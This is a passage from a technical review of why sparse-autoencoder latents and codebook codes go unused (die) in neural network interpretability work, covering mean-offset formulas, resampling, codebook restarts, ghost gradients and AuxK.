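1. Encoder rows start as random unit vectors. The dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector v in d dimensions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d.
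2. Shifts therefore vary across latents with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. A latent's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations. C is the level that one token in N is expected to exceed, so C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C ≈ 4.26.
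4. A latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because then even the largest signal can't bring the score above zero.

Dividing that limit by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ).

The dimension d cancels, so the same formula applies to models of any width. The number of tokens has little effect, since C rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 as the token count grows from 10,000 to 1 million.

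For TopK selection, the limit is higher, because a latent has to reach the top k of n instead of just exceeding zero. If γ is large, shifts differ between latents by much more than signals can make up, so nearly the same k latents win on every token. The score needed to win is then roughly constant, at t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations of the shifts. This gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ).

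For k = 64, n = 8,192 and γ = 5, t_k ≈ 2.42 and C/γ ≈ 0.85. The formulas then give Φ(−0.85) ≈ 20% for the share of latents that never score above zero and Φ(1.57) ≈ 94% for the share that never clear the higher limit, which includes the first 20%. Of the 8,192 latents, about 480 would be live, 1,600 would never have a positive score, and 6,100 would have positive scores on some tokens but never clear the higher limit.

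| γ | Latents whose score is never positive | All dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| approaching infinity | 50% | 99.2% |

The bottom row follows from symmetry. Half the latents point away from the mean, and when the mean is extremely large, only the 64 that point most strongly toward it are ever selected.

### How well the formulas fit

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations with one constant outlier coordinate whose size they controlled. The death rate always rose with γ. In a second test, they kept the mean fixed and varied the spread. The death rates followed the same curves, which shows that they depend on the ratio between mean and spread, not on the mean alone.

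Across 454 combinations of model and layer, using real activations, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These are strong for a formula with no fitted parameters, but a rank correlation only measures how well γ puts the layers in order. The combinations also aren't independent, because they come from just 19 models. Only 87 of them are layers of language models.

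The predicted level is sometimes too high. In two protein models, layers with γ between about 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted. The derivation assumes normally distributed signals, but signals in these layers have heavier tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3. Replacing C with 8 at γ = 5 lowers the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU from 20% to about 5%.

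Simon and colleagues apply layer norm to each token before computing γ, because the length of a token's activation vector doesn't affect which latents score highest on it. Without this step, γ and the dead share were *negatively* correlated across the layers of one vision model (−0.61), so computing γ from raw activations could lead to the wrong conclusion.

GPT-2 has a γ below 1, which fits with it having almost no dead latents. But in another language model, ModernBERT, 55% of the latents at one layer were dead at the start.

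### Why some latents recover quickly and others hardly at all

Training could in principle remove the offset by moving the SAE's bias b to μ. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial activations and found that latents that are dead because of TopK and those that are dead because of ReLU recover at very different speeds.

With γ = 20, most latents that were dead because of TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps. At first, the live latents that point toward the mean need large activations to reconstruct it. Once they learn to do this, their activations shrink, which lowers the score needed to enter the top k and lets other latents in. The dead latents recovered at nearly the same speed when the researchers froze the bias.

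Latents dead by ReLU recovered only as b approached μ. Their number was still falling after 2 million steps (about 8 billion samples) and hadn't reached zero. With the bias frozen, they never recovered. How far the bias gets depends on γ:

- For γ up to 5, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps.
- For γ around 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps.
- For γ of 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% in that time, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

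The bias learns the mean slowly because the live latents learn it first. The gradient for an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, while the gradient for the bias doesn't. Once the latents have learned the mean, little reconstruction error is left to change the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

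Recovery also creates new dead latents. As the activations of live latents shrink, some fall below zero, and those latents become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, this cancelled about half of the recovery from death by TopK, and from γ = 30 onward, nearly all of it. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, death by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while death by ReLU rose by 76. The number of dead latents can therefore stay flat even when the set of dead latents and the cause of their death change almost completely. AuxK helps at moderate γ but not at high γ because it mainly prevents these new deaths and gives no gradient to latents with negative scores.

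The absolute size of the mean activation also affects whether dead latents recover, although it doesn't affect the initial death rate. One layer of AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and one layer of ESM3 both have γ ≈ 15, and in both about 98% of latents started dead, as the formula predicts. But the mean activation has a norm of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, the dead share was still 98% in AlphaFold3 but had fallen to 83% in ESM3.

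### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Subtracting the mean removes the shift, but latents can still die under TopK. If the activations vary mostly along a few directions, latents that line up with those directions have much larger signals than the rest and take most of the top-k places, so the others die even without an offset.

The extreme case is Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 4 of 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. After Simon and colleagues subtracted the mean from the activations, 73% of the autoencoder's latents were still dead at the start of training, and about 58% were dead at the end. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, eliminated these dead latents. In early layers of four other models, 20–25% of latents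 were dead after the mean was subtracted.

Whether a latent stays in use depends on when its signal peaks as well as how large the signal is. When a few underlying patterns drive most of the scores, a latent with a fairly large signal can go unused because its signal rises and falls with a slightly larger one, which outscores it even at its peaks. Another latent with a smaller signal can stay in use because it peaks when the largest signals are weak.

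Simon and colleagues credit *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) with linking dead latents to low-rank structure in attention activations, meaning that the activations vary in few directions. This structure should also affect codebooks on attention heads, because random codes with only a small component along those directions would have low cosine similarity with every activation and would rarely be selected.

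### Latents that die during training

A good starting point doesn't protect a latent for the rest of training. The clearest cause of later deaths is the L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs. For an active latent, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

∂L/∂z_i = −2 d_i·(x − x̂) + λ.

The first term rewards the latent for pointing toward the part of the input activation that the SAE hasn't yet reconstructed. If d_i·(x − x̂) is less than λ/2, the penalty outweighs this term and training lowers the latent's activation. Many decoder directions can fall below this threshold early in training, which fits Anthropic's explanation of the ultralow density cluster.

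Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It had no dead latents at the start because they had centered the activations, but about 80% of the latents died during training with the strongest penalty they tried, λ = 0.1.

They also name high learning rates as a cause, since large updates can overshoot and drive a latent to zero. Their evidence for this is less clear because the text and caption disagree about a sweep on artificial data. The text says that raising the learning rate alone increased the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, whether or not the activations were centered, but the caption gives less than 6% at every learning rate with centering.

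The optimizer can also keep a latent dead. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. Both averages decay toward zero while a latent is inactive. With the common decay settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the first gradient after a long inactive period produces a step of about 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate, while a steady gradient produces a step about equal to the learning rate. The larger step can make a latent that has just fired inactive again. The same could happen to codes, but Tamkin and colleagues used 0.99 for the second setting, which makes the first step about as large as a steady one.

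### Whether a large mean would also kill codes

A codebook has no zero threshold and no sparsity penalty. For each token, it selects the k codes most similar to the input, even if every similarity is negative. A ReLU therefore can't cause a code to die, and at least k codes are always live. A code can die only if it is never among the k most similar codes for any token.

That competition resembles TopK selection, so the TopK formula may also apply to it. This is an untested extrapolation, not a result of Simon and colleagues or of Tamkin and colleagues. It assumes that the codes start as random directions of about equal length. Cosine similarity would then rank the codes by their dot products with the activation, as an untrained TopK SAE ranks its latents, and the dot products would split into shift and signal in the same way.

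At γ = 5, a typical activation lies about 11 degrees from the mean activation, while random codes in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the mean. So the few codes that lean toward the mean would be selected for almost every activation.

With 10,000 codes and k = 1, t_k is 3.72. At γ = 5, the formula gives a dead fraction of Φ(3.72 − 0.85) ≈ 99.8% at initialization, which leaves about 21 live codes. A larger k would lower the dead fraction, to about 99% at k = 8 and 93% at k = 100.

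The closest experimental evidence comes from Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*, who used ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity. They drew 10,000 data points from one disk and 400 codes from another disk of the same size. The share of codes used rose from 2% when the disks were far apart to 100% when they overlapped completely.

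They also trained codebooks on data with a fixed distribution, so there was no drift. When the data's mean was offset from the codes by 5 standard deviations in every coordinate (γ = 5), all four existing training methods they tried did poorly. An offset alone can therefore leave codes unused, and training doesn't reliably fix this.

The 99.8% estimate could still be wrong for a codebook in a language model. One reason is that the formula assumes the score needed to win is constant. This is least accurate at k = 1, where a code has to outscore a single leading code whose own score also fluctuates. Roughly correcting for this by multiplying C by √2 raises the estimate to about 60 live codes, which still leaves more than 99% dead.

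The assumed γ matters more. GPT-2's γ is below 1, and Simon and colleagues found the TopK formula accurate only when γ is above about 3. They also measured γ in the residual stream, whereas codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, where γ could be quite different.

Layer norm before the codebook probably doesn't remove the offset. It subtracts the average over the coordinates of one activation, not the average over tokens, so a coordinate that is large on every token stays large relative to the others. In most GPT-2 layers, applying layer norm increased the measured γ, by a median factor of 2.5. A layer norm with a learned shift could cancel the offset during training, much as an SAE's bias does.

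Training could keep an unused code dead or bring it back into use. With k = 1, the reconstruction loss pulls the selected code toward the activations that selected it, which makes it more similar to them and makes other codes less likely to replace it. The codebook would then have no equivalent of the falling threshold that revives latents in an SAE. But the model also adapts during training, and its activations may spread out or shift toward previously unused codes.

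Results from the finite-state-machine model suggest that the prediction fails there. Over the model's 1.31 million evaluation tokens, even the more generous version of the formula predicts only about 90 live codes per codebook at γ = 5. Every codebook after the first layer had at least 247, and one had 3,071. Either the offset in those layers is smaller than assumed, or training brought many codes into use. Measuring γ at each codebook's input and counting the codes that win before the first training step would distinguish these explanations without any training.

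## Replacing unused entries during training

Since no gradient reaches a dead entry, the most direct repair is to overwrite it with a vector taken from the data. SAE researchers call this resampling, and codebook researchers call it a restart or reset. Replacing a latent involves more parts than replacing a code and is more likely to disturb the working entries.

### Resampling a latent

Bricken and colleagues trained each SAE for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors. Their resampling procedure has six steps:

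1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss L_i on each of 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input the probability p_i = L_i² / Σ_j L_j².
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and use it as the new decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
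6. Reset the Adam optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that changed.

Step 3 favours inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a concept that no latent represents, and the loss on such inputs is ten times the usual loss. Drawing in proportion to the squared loss raises the probability of picking one of these inputs from 0.00001 to about 0.001. With 1,000 dead latents to replace, about one would start on the missing concept on average, compared with 0.01 under uniform draws. However, the loss also grows with the length of the activation. An activation twice as long with the same relative reconstruction error has about four times the squared error, so it is about 16 times as likely to be drawn, whether or not it contains anything new.

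Step 1 counts a latent as dead only if it never fires in a window of 12,500 steps, which covers 102.4 million activations. By the 3/N rule, such a latent very probably fires less than once in 34 million tokens. Most latents in the ultralow density cluster fire more often than this. In one SAE, Bricken and colleagues found that the cluster centred on about one firing in 10 million tokens, or about ten per window. The procedure would therefore leave nearly all of these latents alone, even though almost none were interpretable. Nanda's procedure would re-initialize them, because it replaced rarely firing latents as well as silent ones.

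All four rounds of replacement fall within the first tenth of training. A latent that fires for the last time after step 87,500 is never replaced, even though Bricken and colleagues list training for too many steps as one cause of dead latents.

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports that resampling dead latents lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that were likely to be interpretable. Resampling also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. The paper describes its evidence for such design choices as anecdotal, without rigorous ablations. One possible explanation it offers is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that training succeeds when some of the random starting weights happen to be well placed. Resampling would then give the SAE more chances to find a good starting direction.

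### Restarting a code

Lu and colleagues name three earlier methods that replace inactive codes with encoder outputs: Jukebox, a music generator, SoundStream, an audio codec, and *Online Clustered Codebook* (Zheng and Vedaldi, 2023), a method for image models. The general procedure is:

1. Count how many vectors selected each code over the last few batches.
2. If the count is below a threshold, draw a vector z from the encoder's recent outputs.
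3. Overwrite the code with z.

*Online Clustered Codebook* uses a gradual version. It moves little-used codes toward sampled encoder outputs, which it calls anchors. Such an update has the form

c_j ← (1 − α_j)·c_j + α_j·z,

where α_j is close to 1 for an unused code and close to 0 for a busy one. With α_j = 1 this is an ordinary restart. Smaller values move the code over several updates, and a code that starts far from the data may win no vectors until it has covered most of the distance.

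In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) tested resets in image autoencoders trained on ImageNet. They reset a code if its count stayed below a threshold over 10 batches, replacing it with an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5, and 2 worked best.

Resets reduced the reconstruction error in both a model with one codebook and a model with two codebooks at different image scales. They also raised perplexity, which measures the effective number of codes in use and is highest when all codes are used equally often. Reyhanian and Wiskott then shortened the code vectors from 64 to 16 dimensions while adding more codes, and the error fell further in both models.

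Using more codes doesn't by itself make a codebook better, however, because a restarted code can be in use and still add little. Lu and colleagues compared image models with about 65,000 codes each. Seven of the models used every code, but their scores on rFID, a measure of how far reconstructed images differ statistically from the originals (lower is better), ranged from 2.10 to 2.88.

### One vector against three matching parts

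A code's vector determines both when the code is selected and what it outputs, so copying an activation into a code sets both correctly. In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, suppose a restart overwrites the dead code e₄ with the activation (3, 1). The cosine similarity between e₄ and that activation is now 1, so the codebook selects e₄ and outputs exactly (3, 1). The other two activations keep their old codes, which are still more similar to them than e₄ is.

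A code copied from an activation also includes the large mean offset that the activations share, which a random code lacks. Restarting dead codes this way should therefore directly fix deaths caused by the offset, provided that the activations don't drift away again.

A new latent needs an encoder vector, a bias and a decoder direction that work together. A good decoder direction has no effect if the latent never activates. If the encoder activates the latent on the wrong tokens, the direction is added to reconstructions that shouldn't contain it. Even if both vectors are right, a strongly negative bias left over from earlier training can keep the latent from activating.

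Resampling starts a latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction, but they usually diverge. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between them was only 0.5. Bricken and colleagues observed that latents with similar decoder directions have encoder vectors that point further apart, which reduces false activations.

The factor of 0.2 controls how strongly a new latent fires. Take the four-latent SAE from the example, but with ReLU selection. The live latents already reconstruct (3, 1) exactly, as 3·e₁ + 1·e₂. If resampling now points e₄ toward (3, 1), its decoder direction becomes about (0.95, 0.32), and the result depends on the length of its encoder vector:

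| Encoder length, relative to live latents | Activation of the new latent | Reconstruction of (3, 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | (6, 2) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | (3.6, 1.2) | 0.4 |

The short encoder vector reduces the damage by a factor of 25. In practice some of the new latent's contribution would be useful, because step 3 favours inputs with a large error.

The same factor can keep a new latent dead under TopK selection. With k = 1, the new latent scores 0.63 and e₁ scores 3, so only e₁ is selected. At full length, the new latent would score 3.16, be selected, and reconstruct the activation exactly. A procedure designed for ReLU SAEs may therefore need a larger factor in a TopK SAE, depending on how high a latent must score to be among the top k.

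### Timing and the jump in loss

| | SAE resampling, Bricken and colleagues | Codebook reset, Reyhanian and Wiskott |
|---|---|---|
| Unused means | no firing in 12,500 steps | fewer than 2 selections in 10 batches |
| Source of the new vector | one input, drawn by squared loss | average of recent encoder outputs |
| Parts to overwrite | decoder direction, encoder vector, encoder bias | the code |
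| Stored values to reset | Adam's averages | running averages behind the code |
| Effect on the loss | sudden spikes | no spikes reported |

Bricken and colleagues still saw sudden loss spikes with the 0.2 factor and found that resampling too often made training diverge. The codebook resets use a window that is more than a thousand times shorter, measured in training steps.

This difference is partly due to geometry. When a codebook replaces each vector with the single nearest code, removing a dead code changes nothing, because no vector was using it. Adding a new code can only shorten each vector's distance to its nearest code or leave it unchanged. A restart therefore cannot raise the reconstruction error at that moment, although later layers may still process the unfamiliar vector poorly. A new ReLU latent can raise the error, because it adds its direction to the reconstruction of every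 input that gives it a positive score, including inputs that the SAE already reconstructed well.

This guarantee is weaker for the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, which select codes by angle, so the most similar code may have the wrong length. For k > 1, the codebook also adds the selected codes without weights. Suppose eight codes contribute equally to reproducing an activation a. If a full copy of a replaces one of them, the output becomes ⅞a + a, nearly twice the correct length. Dividing the copy by k fixes this without affecting when it is selected.

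In both methods, a reset must also account for stored values. Reyhanian and Wiskott update their codes with running averages instead of gradients. In the usual form of this rule, each code equals a running sum of its assigned vectors divided by a running count. A reset must overwrite the sum and count as well as the code, or the next update will restore the old code.

In an SAE, resetting Adam's averages probably matters less. With the common decay settings, they have already shrunk to almost zero after a latent has been inactive for 12,500 steps. Resetting them also doesn't prevent the oversized first step after a long inactive period. That would require restarting Adam's step count for those weights, because Adam uses the count to correct for averages that start at zero.

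Replacing entries late in training leaves the new ones little time to learn. Lu and colleagues stop replacing codes and freeze the encoder once the loss that pulls encoder outputs toward their codes has gone 10 epochs without a new low. The codebook and decoder then adapt to the fixed activations.

### When replaced entries fail

A replaced latent can die again. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps in all the SAEs of their language-model benchmark in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. One was a gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. It had 32,768 latents and trained for 225,000 steps on MLP outputs from Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

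With an average of 64 active latents per token, 74% of the autoencoder's latents were dead at the end of training, despite about 17 rounds of resampling. If each round overwrote every dead latent, most of these must have stopped firing after the last round or never fired after being replaced. Whether the same latents died repeatedly can't be determined from the final count.

An SAE that keeps the k scores of largest magnitude, positive or negative, had no dead latents in the same comparison. Both SAEs used the same resampling interval, so the gated SAE's dead latents probably result more from its selection rule and training loss than from too little resampling. But the reconstructions from the SAE without dead latents explained 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with 71% for the gated SAE.

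Resampling can also reset several dead entries to the same input. If each of 10,000 dead latents independently draws one of 819,200 inputs, about 61 pairs will share an input even when all inputs are equally likely, and favouring high-loss inputs creates more such pairs. Two latents with identical encoder vectors, decoder directions and biases receive identical gradients, so they stay identical unless something else separates them. Drawing without replacement prevents exact copies, but resampling may still place many latents on slightly different examples of the same difficult input.

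A large mean activation makes this worse. At an outlier severity of 5, the cosine similarity between two typical activations is about 25/26 ≈ 0.96, so decoder directions copied from them are nearly parallel even if the tokens have little in common. Each new latent would mostly add more of the mean, which the SAE's bias b can already supply. Bricken and colleagues' written procedure scales the input vector itself. Subtracting b from it first would leave the part that varies between tokens.

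Replacement can also create identical codes. The first MLP of the finite-state-machine model receives only about ten distinct inputs, and its codebook has 9,989 dead codes, so restarts would copy the same few vectors thousands of times. At k = 1, only one of several identical codes can be selected, so the rest would stay dead and be overwritten again at the next check. Resetting dead codes to an average of recent outputs carries a similar risk, because codes reset to the same average are identical.

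The third failure comes from parameters that resampling leaves unchanged. In Wieciech and colleagues' sign-aware gated SAE, one latent can represent both directions along an axis. The SAE computes a gate score π_i for each latent from the activation. The latent fires positively if π_i > δ_i⁺, negatively if π_i < −δ_i⁻, and otherwise stays inactive. The SAE learns both thresholds separately for each latent.

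This SAE sometimes collapsed when trained at full width on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. In the worst case, R² fell to −4.3, far worse than always outputting the mean activation (R² = 0). Among the runs analyzed, the ones that collapsed were exactly those in which resampling did not also reset the thresholds of dead latents. The recommended configuration prevents the collapse by combining these resets with small initial thresholds.

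Judging by the equations, keeping old thresholds could cause problems because overwriting a latent's direction changes the range of its gate scores, while its threshold still fits the old direction. If the threshold is too high, the new latent doesn't fire, and if it is too low, the latent fires on many unrelated tokens and adds its direction to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs also learn a threshold for each latent, so they could have the same problem.

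The resets aren't always necessary. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, training was stable without them, and 0.8% of latents were dead either way. Very small initial thresholds were harmful there, and starting at 0.001 left 27% of latents dead.

### Restarts in a codebook language model

Jukebox, SoundStream and the image models use codebooks to compress audio or images. Tamkin and colleagues instead use them as bottlenecks between the layers of a language model. Their paper describes no restarts, but the training code they released may still include them.

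The live-code counts of the finite-state-machine model are weak evidence that it was trained without restarts. Most codes in its later layers are dead, but codes copied from recent activations would probably be chosen for at least a few of the 1.31 million evaluation tokens, because activations in those layers depend on several earlier digits. Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from starting the codes at cluster centres (k-means initialization), but that result doesn't show whether replacing codes later would help.

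The settings used for images would need a much longer window to suit language. At Tamkin and colleagues' batch sizes, 10 batches would contain about 0.66 to 2.6 million WikiText-103 tokens. If firings are independent, a code that correctly represents a concept occurring once per million tokens has a 26% to 86% chance of firing fewer than twice in that window. A threshold of 2 would repeatedly replace such codes even though they were working. Over Bricken and colleagues' window of 102.4 million activations, the same code would fire about 100 times and would not be replaced.

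## Losses that send gradients to unused entries

Replacing an entry changes it all at once, which can disturb the entries that already work. A gentler method adds a loss term that depends on the dead entries, so that every training step moves them a little. SAE researchers have mainly used two such terms, ghost gradients and AuxK, which both train dead latents to reconstruct the part of each activation that the live latents miss.

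### How ghost gradients work

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. For each activation x, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂ and the reconstruction loss.
2. Find the dead latents, here those that have not fired for 2 million tokens.
3. Run the SAE again with only these latents and an exponential in place of the ReLU. A dead latent with score s_i gets the activation exp(s_i), so the dead latents together output u = Σ exp(s_i)·d_i.
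4. Multiply u by c = ‖r‖ / (2‖u‖), which makes it half as long as the residual.
5. Compute the ghost loss, ‖r − c·u‖².
6. Multiply the ghost loss by a factor m that makes it as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

Backpropagation treats c and m as constants. The gradient for a dead latent's score is then

∂L/∂s_i = −2·m·c·exp(s_i) · d_i·(r − c·u).

The exponential exp(s_i) has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent that never fires gets a gradient. A ReLU in its place would output zero for that latent and pass no gradient. The latent's score rises if its decoder direction d_i points toward the part of the residual that the ghost output doesn't yet reconstruct, and d_i also turns toward that part.

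The unsigned *A note on ghost grads* warns against adding the decoder bias b to the ghost output, a mistake its author found in a couple of independent implementations. The ordinary reconstruction x̂ already contains b, so the dead latents would have to cancel a second copy of it to fit the residual.

Jermyn and Templeton chose the half length in step 4 so that the gradient would tend to raise scores and bring latents back to life. The formula supports this only if the ghost output already points roughly the right way. With a single dead latent at an angle θ to the residual, the last factor becomes

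d_i·(r − c·u) = ‖r‖·(cos θ − ½),

which is positive only when θ is below 60 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the residual, so the gradient should at first lower the latent's score while turning its decoder direction. The same 60-degree limit determines whether the combined output of many dead latents grows or shrinks.

Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and that the SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training. Jermyn and Templeton argued that it could still be worthwhile, because very wide SAEs often had more than half of their latents dead even with resampling. If exactly half are dead, a ghost-gradient SAE of half the width has as many live latents and takes about the same compute. If more than half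 are dead, the ghost-gradient SAE takes less.

### Why ghost gradients fell out of use at Anthropic

In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients. The code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so ghost gradients were applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also wrote that ghost gradients had helped a lot with one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

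By March, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and made other changes to its training, and several techniques it had recommended then no longer meaningfully improved results. Its January and February notes both refer readers to the March update for its changed view of ghost gradients. The April recipe dropped ghost gradients and resampling, and Anthropic wrote that neither had lowered the loss under the new setup.

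Under the April recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so ghost gradients had few to revive, and that result doesn't show that they can't revive latents. Wider SAEs may have more dead latents to revive. Gao and colleagues cite a 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million latents were live.

### Google DeepMind's replication

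Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from 2024, has the most informative independent test of ghost gradients. It covers SAEs on MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream, in models from a single layer up to Pythia-2.8B. The team compared methods by how much of the language model's loss each SAE recovered at a given sparsity, which is a better test than counting live latents. Ghost gradients did better than training with no repair but typically worse than resampling.

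The team found a likely reason by differentiating the ghost loss. Step 4 fixes the length of the combined ghost output no matter how many latents are dead, so each dead latent's gradient grows as the number of dead latents falls. A lone dead latent in a wide SAE would get a gradient thousands of times larger than it would if half the latents were dead.

Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead fixes this. If D of n latents are dead, each dead latent's share of the gradient is roughly proportional to 1/D. Multiplying by D/n makes it roughly proportional to 1/n, which doesn't depend on D. With this change, ghost gradients performed about as well as resampling.

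Adam complicates the explanation because it rescales gradients by their recent size. A dead latent gets gradients only from the ghost loss, so a constant factor on that loss would cancel out. The factor can still matter, however, because the share of dead latents changes during training and latents move between live and dead.

The same reasoning may explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Treating every latent as dead divides the fixed-length ghost output among all of them, so each one gets a smaller gradient. In Google DeepMind's tests on a one-layer model, the original loss kept improving as the team extended this treatment from 0 to 100,000 steps, but the rescaled loss hardly changed.

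Some training runs also diverged. The team traced this to latents that were counted as dead but occasionally fired strongly, because the exponential turns a score of 20 into an activation of about 485 million. Such cases are more likely when the window for counting a latent as dead is short. If firings are independent, a latent that fires once per million tokens has a 14% chance of not firing in Anthropic's 2-million-token window and so being counted as dead. The team replaced exp(s) with exp(min(s, 0)), which never exceeds 1 and gives truly dead latents the same gradient as before. Training did not diverge this way again.

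In its replication, Google DeepMind also estimated a lower overhead than Anthropic had. Running the decoder twice made each gradient step about 50% slower, but total training time rose by about half as much or less, because some of that time goes to loading data. Even so, Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling by default.

A low dead count can hide a faulty implementation. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a post about open-source SAEs, credited ghost gradients with removing the need for resampling and allowing training on only 300 million tokens. A later edit reported a bug in the implementation. The bug had gone unnoticed because the SAE had also become smaller, which can reduce the number of dead latents by itself.

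### AuxK

Gao and colleagues replaced ghost gradients with a simpler loss for their TopK SAEs, which Anthropic describes as a variant of its own method. It works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ left by the normal forward pass.
3. Take the k_aux dead latents with the highest scores and reconstruct the error from them, as ê = W_dec z.
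4. Add the auxiliary loss to the main one:

L_total = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·‖e − ê‖², with α = 1/32.

The usual k_aux is 512, and Gao and colleagues recommend a power of two close to half the activation's dimension. They found that training was not very sensitive to k_aux or α. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the latent scores that the encoder computes in the normal pass. At large scale the auxiliary loss very occasionally became undefined, and the code then sets it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

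AuxK has no exponential and doesn't force the dead latents' output to a fixed length. This avoids both the divergence and the dependence on the number of dead latents that Google DeepMind found in the original ghost loss.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in a GPT-2 small test with 2 million latents and k = 32 when they did nothing to prevent it. They attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to AuxK and tied initialization, which starts each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector. When they used either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell.

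Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 used both and ended with 7% of its latents dead, or more than a million. They did not have the resources to train it to convergence. The number of dead latents usually fell during training, so a longer run might have left fewer.

A shortage of places in the auxiliary reconstruction probably doesn't explain the remaining dead latents. At the usual batch size of 131,072 tokens, a k_aux of 512 gives 67 million places per training step, or about 60 for each of the 1.1 million dead latents if spread evenly. But the places go to the highest scores, so some latents may get very few or none.

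AuxK is also not clearly better than resampling at keeping latents live. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU and gated SAEs on GPT-2 small, resampling dead latents four times. These SAEs had about as many dead latents as the TopK SAEs trained with AuxK, or fewer. This isn't a controlled comparison of AuxK and resampling, because the SAEs also differ in how they select active latents.

### What AuxK does to a dead latent

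The two-dimensional example shows how AuxK and ghost gradients differ. The live latents e₁, e₂ and e₃ stay the same, with k = 1, and a new latent replaces e₄. Its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder vector is half as long, (0.3, 0.4). A live latent scores higher than the new one on each of the three activations, so the new latent is dead over these tokens.

| Activation | Error left by the live latent | Score of the dead latent | Score needed to be selected | Effect of ghost gradients | Effect of AuxK |
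|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.3 | above 3 | raises the score | lowers it toward 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1.5 | above 3 | raises the score | lowers it toward 0.6 |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | above 2 | raises the score | none |

On the first two activations, AuxK lowers the score because the error vector is short and a smaller activation of this latent would fit it better. This moves the latent further from being selected. AuxK does improve the latent's decoder direction by turning it toward the error. On the third activation, the score is negative, and AuxK applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error, so the latent gets no gradient.

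This fits measurements by Simon and colleagues on artificial activations with an outlier severity γ of 20. Latents dead by TopK revived on about the same timescale with or without AuxK. AuxK mainly helped by preventing the new deaths by ReLU that occur as the activations of live latents shrink. It gives gradients to latents that have dropped out of the top k but still have positive scores, which helps keep those scores above zero.

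Simon and colleagues expected AuxK to also make the SAE's bias approach the mean activation faster, but they found no noticeable speed-up. AuxK therefore does not help latents that start with negative scores on every input, which make up most of the latents dead by ReLU when γ is 30 or more. On one ESM3 layer with γ ≈ 8, AuxK cut the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off.

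One of their own results doesn't fit this account well. In a separate experiment on artificial activations with γ = 40, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents to nearly zero after about 800,000 steps, while the SAE without it had not recovered after 2 million. Simon and colleagues attribute this to AuxK giving gradients to latents that would otherwise stay stuck. AuxK's limited effect at high γ may therefore be partly due to too little training.

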